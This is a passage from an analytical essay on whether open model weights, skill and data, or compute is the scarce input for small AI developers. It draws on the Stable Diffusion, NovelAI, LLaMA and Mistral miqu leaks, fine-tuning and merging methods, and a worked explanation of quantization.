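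Since then companies have put much more effort into their own scaffolds, and METR has tested whether these improve results. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares METR's general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI tuned for their own models. The measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with METR's scaffold in 50.7% of samples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

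METR's versions of the two products were somewhat rough, and the originals are designed for a person to check in on the work, which nobody did in these tests. Even so, building the software around a well-trained model does not look like the scarce skill. A small group can build a good enough scaffold, but the training skill that Lambert and Beren describe is harder to acquire.

### A tenth of the compute

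Anson Ho makes the case for compute in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, the Epoch AI essay that reported the scores of the R1 distillations. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and Ho asks whether a large company that far behind could keep up by using its compute better.

He applies a demanding test, under which a method closes the gap only if it helps the poorer company more than the richer one. The poorer company's three options are to invent better methods, copy its rivals' methods, or train on the outputs of its rivals' models.

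Ho thinks invention is more likely to favour richer companies. He grants that a shortage of compute pushes companies such as DeepSeek towards risky, efficient ideas that a richer company might not try at full scale. But testing ideas takes compute, and AI companies use most of their compute for experiments rather than final training runs. Richer companies can also pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Many of the largest advances, including the Transformer design behind today's language models and the first reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI.

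Some methods also work better at larger scale. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gains in pretraining efficiency over the past decade to methods whose benefit grows with compute. Most of the methods the group tested gave small gains at any scale, which together came to less than a factor of ten. If most gains do depend on scale, a small developer that learns a method from a large developer's paper gets only part of its value.

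Copying helps more, but Ho doubts that it can make up for a tenfold gap either. He gives two examples where copying worked. Academics built RoseTTAFold, a rival to Google DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold 2, within seven months and with few public details. It scored 80.3% against AlphaFold 2's 90.2% on a measure of how closely the predicted shapes match the real ones, and Ho estimates that it used about half the compute. Several companies also had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

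Ho thinks the poorer companies probably cannot close the gap with the rich ones, though he does not rule it out. A copier still has to run experiments to find out what works and then train a model, perhaps for three months, while the leader moves on. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if copying were enough. Ideas and staff also move towards the rich companies, which can read every open publication. Ho finds training on rivals' outputs the most promising of the three options, but he guesses that it would only narrow the gap several-fold.

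Developments since then have weakened the more pessimistic version of this argument. In July 2026, Lambert and Brand said that the leading Chinese laboratories were keeping up better than they had expected. Lambert had thought that the rising cost of training would widen the gap between closed and open models, but the gap seemed to be shrinking. They suggested that the Chinese companies may have much more compute than before, through overseas data centres, smuggled chips and domestic chips, and that they have fewer customers to serve with it. That would support Ho's view that compute is the deciding factor. But the companies may also get more out of each dollar, partly because catching up costs less than leading, which would count against his view.

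Actors with fewer resources run short of compute sooner, when they try to use the weights they have downloaded. Brand says that just loading Kimi K3, before any training, takes a whole server of Nvidia's B300 chips.

### The base model that everyone already has

Nearly all of this evidence is compatible with the view that strong weights are the scarce input, because the groups in these accounts already had a strong base model. MiniMax and Zhipu pretrain their own, and METR used GPT-4. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training and more RL compute drove its progress for 18 months. The long process Lambert describes starts from a base model, as does training in any RL environment.

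While strong weights are easy to get, teams that have them will name whatever else they lack as the scarce input, usually good tasks, experienced people or chips. Interviews with these teams cannot show what would happen if the next strong model never came out. A new release can still matter a great deal to groups with fewer resources. Lambert and Brand expect that outsiders could fine-tune Kimi K3 to match the leading closed models in many narrow fields, which no group could do by spending $1 million on pretraining its own model.

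The OpenAI case shows a weakness in this reply. If one base model can support 18 months of rapid improvement, a group cut off from new weights could keep improving the old ones for a long time, provided it had the data, skill and compute. OpenAI had far more of all three than any small group does. To tell whether a small group would be stopped first by the lack of new weights or by the lack of these other inputs, we would need to know what happens when access changes.

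The three views lead to different expectations about such changes:

| Scarce input | Strong weights become available | Developers withhold new weights | Enhancement gets more expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Many small groups quickly build good specialised versions, even with ordinary skill | Small groups fall behind as closed models improve, however good their data and methods | Small groups still gain a lot by downloading finished models, because the developer has paid for the enhancement |
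| Skill and data | Groups with the same weights get very different results, and a few expert teams make most of the useful improvements | Expert teams keep improving old base models, so the gap opens slowly | Groups with good tasks, graders or user data pull ahead of others with the same weights |
| Compute | Few people can run or retrain the model until somebody makes that cheaper | Well-funded organisations pretrain replacements, and groups with $1 million cannot | Free weights help small groups less, and most improvements come from large developers |

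## What followed the release of Stable Diffusion and the NovelAI leak

In 2022 image generation provided a fairly direct test of what small groups do when strong weights become available. Researchers were publishing their methods, but the strongest text-to-image models stayed closed. OpenAI offered DALL-E 2 only through its own service, and Google had not released Imagen. In August the start-up Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a somewhat weaker model, for anyone to download.

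### The model and its cost

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. It makes a picture by starting from random noise and cleaning it up step by step, guided by a text prompt. This takes a lot of compute on full-size images, so a separate network, the autoencoder, compresses them first. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card*, an image of 512 × 512 pixels with three colour values each becomes a 64 × 64 grid with four values at each point, or 48 times fewer numbers. The main network, the U-Net, works only on this grid, and the autoencoder turns the result back into a picture. A text encoder, CLIP, which OpenAI had already released, converts the prompt into numbers that steer the U-Net.

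Patrick Esser of the company Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the work on Stable Diffusion. Stability AI offered the weights to researchers first, according to its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. The weights reportedly leaked on the forum 4chan before the public release, according to the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of reported harms. The public release was on 22 August, according to PetaPixel's *Open Source AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Released to the Public* (2022).

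Training Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 GPU-hours on 256 Nvidia A100 chips. In The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000*, Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, put the cost at about $600,000 and guessed that DALL-E 2 had needed around a million GPU-hours. The article rated DALL-E 2 the better model. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the model needed 6.9 GB of memory to run, which many gaming graphics cards had.

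A less-resourced actor with $1 million could have paid the $600,000 for the compute used to train Stable Diffusion, so lack of money for compute can't fully explain why small groups had no such model before August 2022. They would also have needed people able to design it, a dataset of billions of captioned images, and money for failed attempts, none of which the $600,000 covers. The cost of training a leading language model is enough by itself to rule out small groups.

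### DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion could draw only what its training data had shown it often. In *Invasive Diffusion* (2022), the writer Andy Baio reported that it drew Mickey Mouse very well but struggled with Garfield, and could not produce a likeness of Baio himself. Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DreamBooth*, offered a way to teach such a model a new subject from a few photographs:

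1. Collect three to five photos of the subject, say one particular dog, and caption each with a rare, meaningless word and the general class, as in "a [V] dog".
2. Fine-tune all layers of the model on these photos until the rare word stands for that dog.
3. Alongside this, train on pictures of ordinary dogs that the model made before the fine-tuning, so that it doesn't forget what other dogs look like.

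Training minimises the error on the subject's photos plus λ times the error on the ordinary dogs, where λ sets how strongly training preserves the model's old knowledge. Ruiz and colleagues found that λ = 1 and about 1,000 training steps worked well. On Stable Diffusion, those steps took about five minutes on one A100.

Ruiz did this work at Google, which built the original version on Imagen. According to Baio, Google announced DreamBooth on 26 August and released no code, citing the risk that "malicious parties" would use it to mislead people. The first outside version dates from 6 September, according to Ecosyste.ms' index entry for the public code project, *Dreambooth-Stable-Diffusion*. Its creator, whom Baio identifies as an Amazon engineer, explained that he had used Stable Diffusion because nobody outside Google could get Imagen's weights. He made small changes to existing code for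 another method, textual inversion, and trained for about 15 minutes on two workstation graphics cards.

Outsiders therefore had DreamBooth working 11 days after Google announced it and 15 days after the release of Stable Diffusion. Withholding the code had delayed them by less than two weeks. Withholding Imagen's weights did keep them from fine-tuning Imagen, but the substitute was nearly as good. In a revised version of their paper, Ruiz and colleagues compared the two base models, using image-recognition software to score how closely the pictures resembled the subject and how well they matched the prompt:

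| Method and base model | Resemblance to subject | Match to prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Real photos of the subject | 0.774 | – |
| DreamBooth on Imagen | 0.696 | 0.306 |
| DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion | 0.668 | 0.305 |
| Textual inversion on Stable Diffusion | 0.569 | 0.255 |

Swapping Imagen for Stable Diffusion lowered the resemblance by about 0.03, while swapping DreamBooth for the weaker method lowered it by about 0.10. The larger drop from changing the method is only weak evidence that skill matters more than weights, because the better method was public and one engineer could reproduce it in days. Without the weights of some good model, he would have had nothing to apply it to.

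Prompting a closed model was a poor substitute for fine-tuning. Ruiz and colleagues gave Imagen a detailed description of a particular clock and gave DALL-E 2 a photo of it, but neither model reproduced the clock faithfully. The advantage of holding the weights may have shrunk since then. The 2024 survey *Text-to-Image Synthesis* describes later methods, such as FastComposer, that need no fine-tuning for each new subject. A developer could offer something similar through an API.

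This is a flawed experiment because Google announced the method only four days after Stable Diffusion's release, so there was no long period when outsiders had the method but no model to use it on. The comparison rests on Imagen staying closed and on the engineer's statement that he chose Stable Diffusion for that reason.

Within two months the method needed hardly any skill. Baio followed a YouTube tutorial and trained a model on 30 photos of himself in 20 minutes, for about $0.40. Ogbogu Kalu, a mechanical engineering student, trained one on 32 pictures by the illustrator Hollie Mengert, who had not agreed to it and called it invasive. The training took 2.5 hours on a rented graphics card and cost less than $2. Stability AI had paid about 300,000 times as much for the base model's compute. Some skill still helped. Another user had got poor results from Mengert's work before Kalu improved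 the set of training images.

### Other tools for Stable Diffusion

DreamBooth produced a full copy of the model for every subject, several gigabytes each. Other methods trained less and produced smaller files. All of them need the weights, though they use them differently:

| Method | Date | What training changes | Hardware | Why it needs the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | August 2022 | The numbers that stand for one new word; the model itself stays fixed | One graphics card | Training traces each error back through the whole model to the new word |
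| DreamBooth | August 2022; September on Stable Diffusion | All layers of the U-Net | Two workstation cards at first, later one cheap rented card | Training overwrites them |
| LoRA for images | December 2022 | Small sets of added weights | One gaming card | The added weights only work together with the originals |
| ControlNet | February 2023 | A copy of part of the U-Net, attached to the fixed original | One high-end gaming card for a small dataset | The copy starts from the original weights and feeds into its inner layers |

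ControlNet lets a user control the composition of a picture, for example with an outline drawing or a human pose. Volunteers wrote web interfaces with buttons and sliders, so few users had to understand how the model or these tools worked. The AUTOMATIC1111 interface appeared within weeks of Stable Diffusion's release, and ComfyUI, where users connect the processing steps in a diagram, followed in early 2023.

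People also began sharing what they had trained. Baio counted more than 700 models in one library on the hosting site Hugging Face by early November 2022, and Civitai, a site for image models, opened that month. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) counted 232,164 items published on Civitai by January 2025. About 94% were adapters, small add-ons such as LoRAs that work only with a compatible base model, and 4% were complete models. These counts don't measure quality, but nearly everything on the site depends on somebody else having released a base model.

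Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Removing such models has limited effect. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined an online community that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, and found that the original site had deleted 63% of the shared models at least once, but that the deleted models remained available through other links.

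### The leak of NovelAI's anime model

NovelAI, a company that sells an AI storytelling service, got access to Stable Diffusion before the public release and fine-tuned it on anime pictures. In October 2022 NovelAI described what it had learned in three months of work on the model:

- Stable Diffusion read the prompt from the last layer of its text encoder. Using the layer before it made the model better at keeping details apart. With the last layer, for example, the prompt "Hatsune Miku, Red Dress" tended to turn the character's hair and eyes red as well.
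- Stability AI's team had trained on square images, and cropping pictures to squares cut off heads and feet. NovelAI sorted its pictures by shape and trained on one shape at a time.
- NovelAI tripled the maximum length of a prompt, from 75 to 225 tokens.
- It trained small extra networks, called hypernetworks, that change the model's style without touching its weights. With little training data they sometimes did better than fine-tuning.

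On 6 October hackers broke into NovelAI's systems, and its code and anime model spread online. NovelAI was explaining its methods publicly anyway, so the model was worth more to outsiders than the techniques. Anyone who downloaded it benefited from NovelAI's experiments, choice of data and spending on computing, without needing to know how to train a model. The leak gave people who could already download the base model an improved version that they lacked the skill to make themselves.

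They passed it on by merging, which needs no training. Two fine-tuned versions of the same base model have the same layout, so every weight in one has a counterpart in the other. The simplest merge averages them:

merged weight = (1 − α) × weight in A + α × weight in B

Merging takes a weighted average of two models' weights, so with α at 0.3 the result is 70% model A and 30% model B. A variant subtracts from B the weights of the base model it was fine-tuned from, then adds the difference to A. An ordinary computer can do either in minutes. Some programs use a different α for each of the U-Net's 25 blocks. Makers of image models try many recipes and keep the ones whose pictures they like. Merging can go wrong, but checking the results takes an eye for pictures more than knowledge of machine learning.

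Many makers of anime models merged the leaked model into their own, then merged the results with one another, until some no longer knew what their models contained. In the Hugging Face discussion *Was the leaked NAI model, or a merge containing it, the base*, a user who wanted to avoid the leaked model asked one maker that question. The maker answered that the base was a different model, but that one of the models merged into it might contain the leaked one, and that they had forgotten which models they had used.

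NovelAI's owner, Anlatan, tried to stop the leaked model from spreading. In a notice to the code-hosting site GitHub, Anlatan (2022) requested the removal of a project that linked to the model and 23 copies of the project, and complained that it had caught the same user once before. Anlatan could not get the merged models removed this way. In August 2024 NovelAI published the old weights itself, for research and personal use.

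It is hard to tell how much the leak added to what hobbyists could do. They were already fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on anime pictures, most visibly in the Waifu Diffusion project, and would probably have caught up with NovelAI's model eventually, so the leak saved them time and money.

### Changing suppliers

In November 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, which replaced OpenAI's text encoder with a different one. Willison (2022) noted in *Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the Importance of Negative Prompts for Good Results* that many old tricks stopped working, such as adding the name of the fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski to a prompt. Many users stayed with version 1.5, which they could keep on their own computers, as API customers could not have done. *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024) still included 1.5 and popular community models descended from it in its safety tests, although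 the original download page for 1.5 had disappeared.

Licences also caused problems. In June 2024 Civitai temporarily banned models derived from Stable Diffusion 3 because it was unsure what the licence allowed, and Stability AI relaxed the terms the next month. In August Black Forest Labs, which Rombach had co-founded, released the Flux models, giving people another base to use. Adapters made for one base generally don't work on another, so somebody has to retrain them after a switch. But people could always switch to another base or keep using an old version.

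For its third anime model, NovelAI started from the weights of SDXL, Stability AI's larger 2023 model, and used about 75,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, more compute than Stability AI had used to train SDXL originally. At $2 to $4 per chip-hour, that would cost $150,000 to $300,000. Starting from SDXL still saved work, as the model could draw coherent pictures after half an hour of training. By version 5, according to NovelAI's *Image Generation Models*, the company was training a model of its own design with 268,000 chip-hours on newer B200s. With paying subscribers, it had grown from building on another company's base model to pretraining its own.

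Hobbyists still start from other people's weights. One base they use in 2026 is Anima, an anime model from CircleStone Labs. ComfyUI Wiki's *Anima Receives Turbo v1.0 and Aesthetic v1.0* (2026) describes two new versions released in July. Anima descends from Cosmos-Predict2, an open model from Nvidia, and its file names show that its text encoder and autoencoder come from Alibaba's Qwen models. *OOO_ANIMA-29B-V10* is oron1208's fine-tune of a version called Anima-2.9B for anime and illustration. *DuckyMix Anima v1* is Duck1ng's merge with a softer, more painterly style, and its page lists 67 fine-tuned models on the same base. Anima's licence forbids commercial use, and these models inherit the restriction. That has not deterred hobbyists, but a company that wanted to sell the results would need another base.

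## What followed the leaks of LLaMA and Mistral's miqu

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. It published the code but gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, under a licence that prohibited commercial use. On 3 March, five months after hackers took NovelAI's anime model, someone posted the weights for anyone to download, and users of the forum 4chan soon claimed to be running LLaMA on their own machines.

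When Vice asked about the leak, Meta did not deny it. It acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process but stood by its policy of sharing models with researchers. It also sent takedown requests, which could not remove the copies people already had. In June, two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that Meta's vetting seemed to have been minimal, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023).

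Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, drew up a timeline of what outsiders did with LLaMA over the next six weeks. It forms part of an internal memo that itself leaked, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the memo in May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. The main steps were:

- 12 March: Artem Andreenko got LLaMA working on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, though too slowly to be useful.
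- 13 March: A Stanford University group announced Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that follows instructions. Eric Wang, a Stanford graduate, then used LoRA to do similar training within hours on one gaming card.
- 18 March: Georgi Gerganov ran LLaMA at a practical speed on a MacBook's ordinary processor, by storing each weight in 4 bits.
- 30 March: A team from several universities released Vicuna, a chatbot. (Sernau's timeline has 19 March, but the team's own announcement carries the later date.)
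- 15 April: Open Assistant, an open project, released a chat model that people preferred to ChatGPT in 48.3% of comparisons, along with its training data.

### What Alpaca and Vicuna cost

LLaMA was a raw base model, so it continued text instead of answering requests. Willison, in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, considered this its biggest weakness, but Alpaca showed that it was cheap to fix.

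In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) wrote that academics who wanted to build a good instruction-following model faced two obstacles, getting a strong pretrained model and getting good instruction data. LLaMA removed the first. To address the second, Taori and colleagues simplified a published method, Self-Instruct. They gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003 examples from a set of 175 human-written instructions and answers and prompted it to write more like them, which produced 52,000 examples.

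The Vicuna Team (2023) instead collected ChatGPT conversations that people had posted on the website ShareGPT. It also rented spare cloud machines that the provider could take back at any moment, which cut the cost of training the larger model from about $1,000 to $300.

| | Alpaca 7B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 52,000 examples from text-davinci-003 | About 70,000 shared ChatGPT conversations |
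| Cost of data | Under $500 | Not counted |
| Fine-tuning | 8 A100 chips for 3 hours, under $100 | 8 A100 chips for a day, about $300 |
| Pretraining of the LLaMA base | 82,000 GPU-hours | 135,000 GPU-hours |
| Judges of quality | The five student authors | GPT-4 |

The largest cost these prices leave out is that of the base model. Pretraining the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA took about 3,400 times as many GPU-hours as turning it into Alpaca. For the larger LLaMA model behind Vicuna, the ratio was about 700. At the price Taori and colleagues paid, at most about $4 per GPU-hour, Meta's pretraining runs would have cost up to $340,000 for the smaller model and $560,000 for the larger one.

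Both sums are below $1 million, so, as with Stable Diffusion, small groups lacked more than the money for the final training run. Outsiders also got the results of Meta's data preparation, earlier experiments and engineering for free.

The prices also leave out labour. Alpaca took less than two months, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). The group later took down its public demo, partly because of the cost of hosting it. Both projects also depended on answers written by models that OpenAI had paid to train.

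### How good the imitations were

Five Stanford students who had worked on Alpaca compared its answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. This is weak evidence that the models were equally good, because the students were judging their own project and the test consisted of everyday requests, such as writing emails and social media posts. The Vicuna Team pointed out that the best chatbots handle such requests so well that people struggle to tell them apart.

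The Vicuna Team wrote 80 harder questions with GPT-4's help and had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers, scoring each out of 10. Vicuna's total was 638 and ChatGPT's was 693. The claim that Vicuna reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality comes from this comparison, and the team labelled it "fun and non-scientific". GPT-4's scores also depended on the opponent: Vicuna's total on the same questions was 704 when compared with Alpaca. The team warned that GPT-4 was poor at judging mathematics and code, which were also Vicuna's weak points.

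The comparison with raw LLaMA is more convincing because the difference was large. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 513 and Vicuna scored 694. For $300, outsiders had turned a model that was awkward to use into a decent assistant. They had not caught up with ChatGPT, though. Gudibande and colleagues showed soon afterwards that this kind of training mostly copied ChatGPT's style.

### The months before the leak

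Outsiders could download language models before LLaMA. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, released GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, in 2021. In 2022, EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B, Meta released OPT in versions of up to 175 billion parameters, and an international collaboration released BLOOM, with 176 billion. The Self-Instruct method appeared that December. Yet when Taori and colleagues began, they saw no accessible model that came close to OpenAI's. There are three plausible explanations.

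Size is part of the explanation. BLOOM and the largest OPT model needed expensive servers, so hobbyists could not do much with them. But GPT-J was slightly smaller than the smallest LLaMA model and would have run on the same computers.

The quality of the base model appears to have mattered. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat GPT-3, a model more than ten times its size, on most benchmarks. Sernau attributed this to Meta having trained relatively small models for a relatively long time, on about a trillion tokens in the case of the smaller ones. Developers' later choices also suggest this. On 28 March the chip company Cerebras published models that it had trained from scratch, and Open Assistant showed that its data could be used with another open model, Pythia-12B. Neither base came with Meta's restrictions, yet Koala, a chatbot from Berkeley, and Open Assistant's best-known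 model both used LLaMA. By then there were also more tools and instructions for LLaMA than for its competitors, so quality may not have been the only reason.

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made many people want a chatbot of their own, and text-davinci-003, the model later used to generate Alpaca's training data. Outsiders then had everything they needed except a strong base model, and Meta announced LLaMA less than three months later. That is too short a time to conclude that they could have done nothing without it. The Stanford group announced Alpaca 17 days after Meta announced LLaMA. Without LLaMA, it might have tried the same recipe on an older model, probably with worse results.

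The quality of the base model still seems the best explanation for why this work centered on LLaMA, while timing helps explain why it went so fast. The evidence for quality's role is indirect because it comes from which model people chose, not from a controlled comparison of GPT-J and LLaMA fine-tuned on the same data.

The Stanford group could have built Alpaca without the leak, because Meta meant to give academics access to LLaMA. The leak gave everyone else access. *Runaway LLaMA* noted at the time that the leak most helped those willing to ignore the licence. The Stanford group, by contrast, held back Alpaca's weights while it asked Meta for guidance. Wang's LoRA version avoided part of this problem, because he could share the small set of added weights without sharing LLaMA. Companies that wanted to sell a product had to wait until July, when Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that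 allowed most commercial use.

### The Google memo

Sernau concluded from the six weeks he had followed that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat. According to Fortune (2023), he borrowed the term from the investor Warren Buffett, who uses it for a lasting advantage that protects a business from competitors. Fortune dates the memo to early April, although the memo's timeline runs to April 15.

Sernau argued that LoRA let almost anyone update a popular model for about $100. Updates could build on each other, with one person adding instruction-following and the next adding dialogue or tool use. Many people working this way would improve small models faster than a company could improve a huge one, and companies that retrained from scratch would throw away the accumulated improvements. Customers would have no reason to pay for a restricted model when a free one was as good. Sernau advised Google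 to publish the weights of some small models and work with outside developers.

He also wrote that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. The $100 paid only for the fine-tuning. Eight of the nine projects in his timeline after the leak built on LLaMA, the exception being the Cerebras models. Sernau recognized this dependence when he compared LLaMA with Stable Diffusion and wrote that in both cases access to a good enough model had set off the activity. But that undercuts his conclusion, because if the activity depended on a strong base model, a company that kept its base model to itself still had an advantage, which Meta had given up with LLaMA.

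The day after Alpaca came out, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, wrote in a post reproduced by the Lifeboat Foundation that fine-tuning was comparatively easy and cheap to copy "if you have a new base comparable to the earlier base model".

Patel and Ahmad disagreed with the memo they published, as did other researchers they asked. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, later said he believed it was genuine but disagreed with its conclusions. More than three years on, its predictions have had mixed results.

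Sernau expected properly licensed models to replace the leaked one, and they did. Google has followed some of his advice. It has published its small Gemma models since 2024, and in July 2026 it joined more than 70 companies in urging policymakers not to ban open weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

The prediction that open models would overtake OpenAI has not come true yet. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, says its model beats some leading closed models in certain categories but trails the best from Anthropic and OpenAI. Customers still pay for closed models, and Anthropic, which does not publish Claude's weights, filed to go public in October 2026.

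The claim that small models would win through faster iteration has held up worst. The leading open models are now enormous, and companies pretrain them from scratch. Sernau was closer to right about improvements accumulating on one base, as OpenAI's long run of models built on GPT-4o showed. But OpenAI used large amounts of RL compute, far more than one person with a laptop has.

A company can cut off people who misuse a model that runs on systems it oversees. CBS News reports that Anthropic banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Sernau called a company's control over how people use its models a fiction, because anyone could pick a free model instead. That is partly right, since someone who loses access can download another model, though it will probably be weaker.

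### Mistral's miqu

Around 28 January 2024, a user going by Miqu Dev posted a 70-billion-parameter model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and someone linked to it on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reported that it used the same prompt format as models from Mistral, a French AI company, and some people guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantized".

Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the company had made miqu. He said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2 as soon as it had its full computing cluster, because it needed something to offer its first customers. The pretraining finished on the day Mistral released Mistral 7B, its first public model.

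Llama 2 came out in July 2023 and Mistral 7B in September, so the retraining took about ten weeks at most. Mensch gave few details, but he seems to have meant continued pretraining of Meta's weights. If so, even a well-funded company that was pretraining its own models had found it quicker to start from someone else's. Anyone who could run the leaked file then benefited from both companies' work.

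Mistral did not try to remove the model. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution".

The leak included only quantized versions, the largest with about 5 bits per weight, according to *Miqu 1 70b Requant iMat*. These were enough to run the model but awkward to train further. A user known as 152334H converted the files back into a full-precision format, which could not recover the detail lost to quantization but let other people use the usual training tools. *Senku 70B Full GGUF* is a fine-tune of the converted model. *miquliz 120b GGUF* is a 120-billion-parameter merge made without any training, by alternately stacking overlapping blocks of layers from miqu and another 70-billion-parameter model. Merges of image models, by contrast, commonly average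 the weights. The stacking recipe came from Goliath-120B, an earlier merge.

Nearly all the tests of miqu were informal, so it is hard to establish how good the model was. The Decoder reported that in most early community tests miqu equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest downloadable model, and that on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. TechBriefly (2024) described another informal test in which miqu did not beat Mixtral and Goliath-120B got a perfect score.

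Outsiders may already have had a model about as good when miqu leaked, since Mistral had released Mixtral in December 2023. If miqu had a lead, it probably ended less than 12 weeks after the leak, on 18 April 2024, when Meta released Llama 3, which also came in a 70-billion-parameter version, with full-precision weights and a licence that companies could use. The leak gave some hobbyists a better model for a few weeks, but it is difficult to point to anything lasting that they could not have done without it.

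### What a leak adds

As of October 2026, no developer had publicly confirmed a leak or theft of a leading closed model's weights in 2025 or 2026. This is limited evidence that none occurred, because a thief who wanted to use the model quietly would have no reason to publish the weights, and the developer might not notice the theft.

Developers take the risk seriously. Anthropic disclosed in its stock market filing that it had delayed pretraining a new base model by more than a month while it strengthened its protection against the theft of weights, according to a Channel NewsAsia report relayed by UA.News in *Anthropic зупинила навчання ШІ-моделі більш ніж на місяць*. In October 2026, security testers got into Anthropic's internal Slack messages through flaws in other companies' software, according to thezvi's *AI #192*. Such messages could help an intruder look for weights. American security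 agencies also accuse Chinese companies of training on the outputs of American models, which requires no break-in, according to Townsend (2026) in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*.

How much a leak adds depends mainly on how far the leaked model is ahead of the best one already available to download. LLaMA was well ahead for its size, while miqu was at most slightly ahead. The effect also depends on whether outsiders can run the model and finish whatever the developer left undone. LLaMA ran on a laptop and needed only a few hundred dollars of instruction training. The benefit lasts until someone releases a comparable model, which took a few months in both cases.

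A leak of one of today's best closed models would differ from the LLaMA and miqu leaks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put closed models less than a year ahead of open ones, so a leak might put outsiders several months ahead of where open models would leave them. They would also get the developer's post-training along with the base model. But a leading closed model may well need a whole server to run, as Kimi K3 does. Companies and governments that already own such machines would gain the most in the first few weeks, while hobbyists would first have to make the model small enough to run.

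## Quantization and the tools that run models on ordinary computers

A person who downloads a model's weights also needs a computer that can hold them in fast memory, and most computers can't hold a large model. The memory required is easy to estimate:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers have traditionally published weights at 16 bits each. At that precision, a model with 7 billion parameters needs 14 GB of memory, which is more than most laptops have free. At 4 bits it needs 3.5 GB.

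| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 7 GB | 3.5 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 5.6 TB | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB |

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 GB of memory. A 70-billion-parameter model is slightly too large to fit on it at 4 bits. Kimi K3 would need more than 40 of these cards, based on the model size given in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026).

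The formula slightly understates the real requirement. A running model also stores intermediate results for every token in the conversation, and the files are somewhat larger because developers keep some parts at higher precision. Hyperstack, a GPU rental company, lists the Kimi K3 download at 1.56 TB.

### Storing weights in fewer bits

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value on a short list. Take four weights, 0.42, −0.91, 0.07 and 1.40, and store them in 4 bits:

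1. Four bits can represent 16 different codes. Use 15 of them for the whole numbers from −7 to 7.
2. Divide the largest weight by 7 to get the step size, 1.40 ÷ 7 = 0.2.
3. Divide every weight by the step size and round, which gives 2, −5, 0 and 7.
4. Save these whole numbers, and save the step size once for the whole group.
5. When the model runs, multiply back to get 0.4, −1.0, 0 and 1.4.

The same procedure at 8 bits uses the whole numbers from −127 to 127, and at 2 bits only −1, 0 and 1.

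| Original weight | After 8 bits | After 4 bits | After 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.419 | 0.4 | 0 |
| −0.91 | −0.915 | −1.0 | −1.4 |
| 0.07 | 0.066 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The errors are tiny at 8 bits and severe at 2. The one large weight causes much of the error because it sets the step size for the other three. Practical tools therefore split the weights into small blocks and give each block its own step size.

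The best-known of these tools is llama.cpp, which Georgi Gerganov wrote to run LLaMA on a MacBook. According to *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI* (Willison, 2026), its first description said that Gerganov had "hacked" it together in an evening and had no idea whether it worked correctly. It now runs a wide range of models on ordinary processors and graphics cards, using files in the GGUF format.

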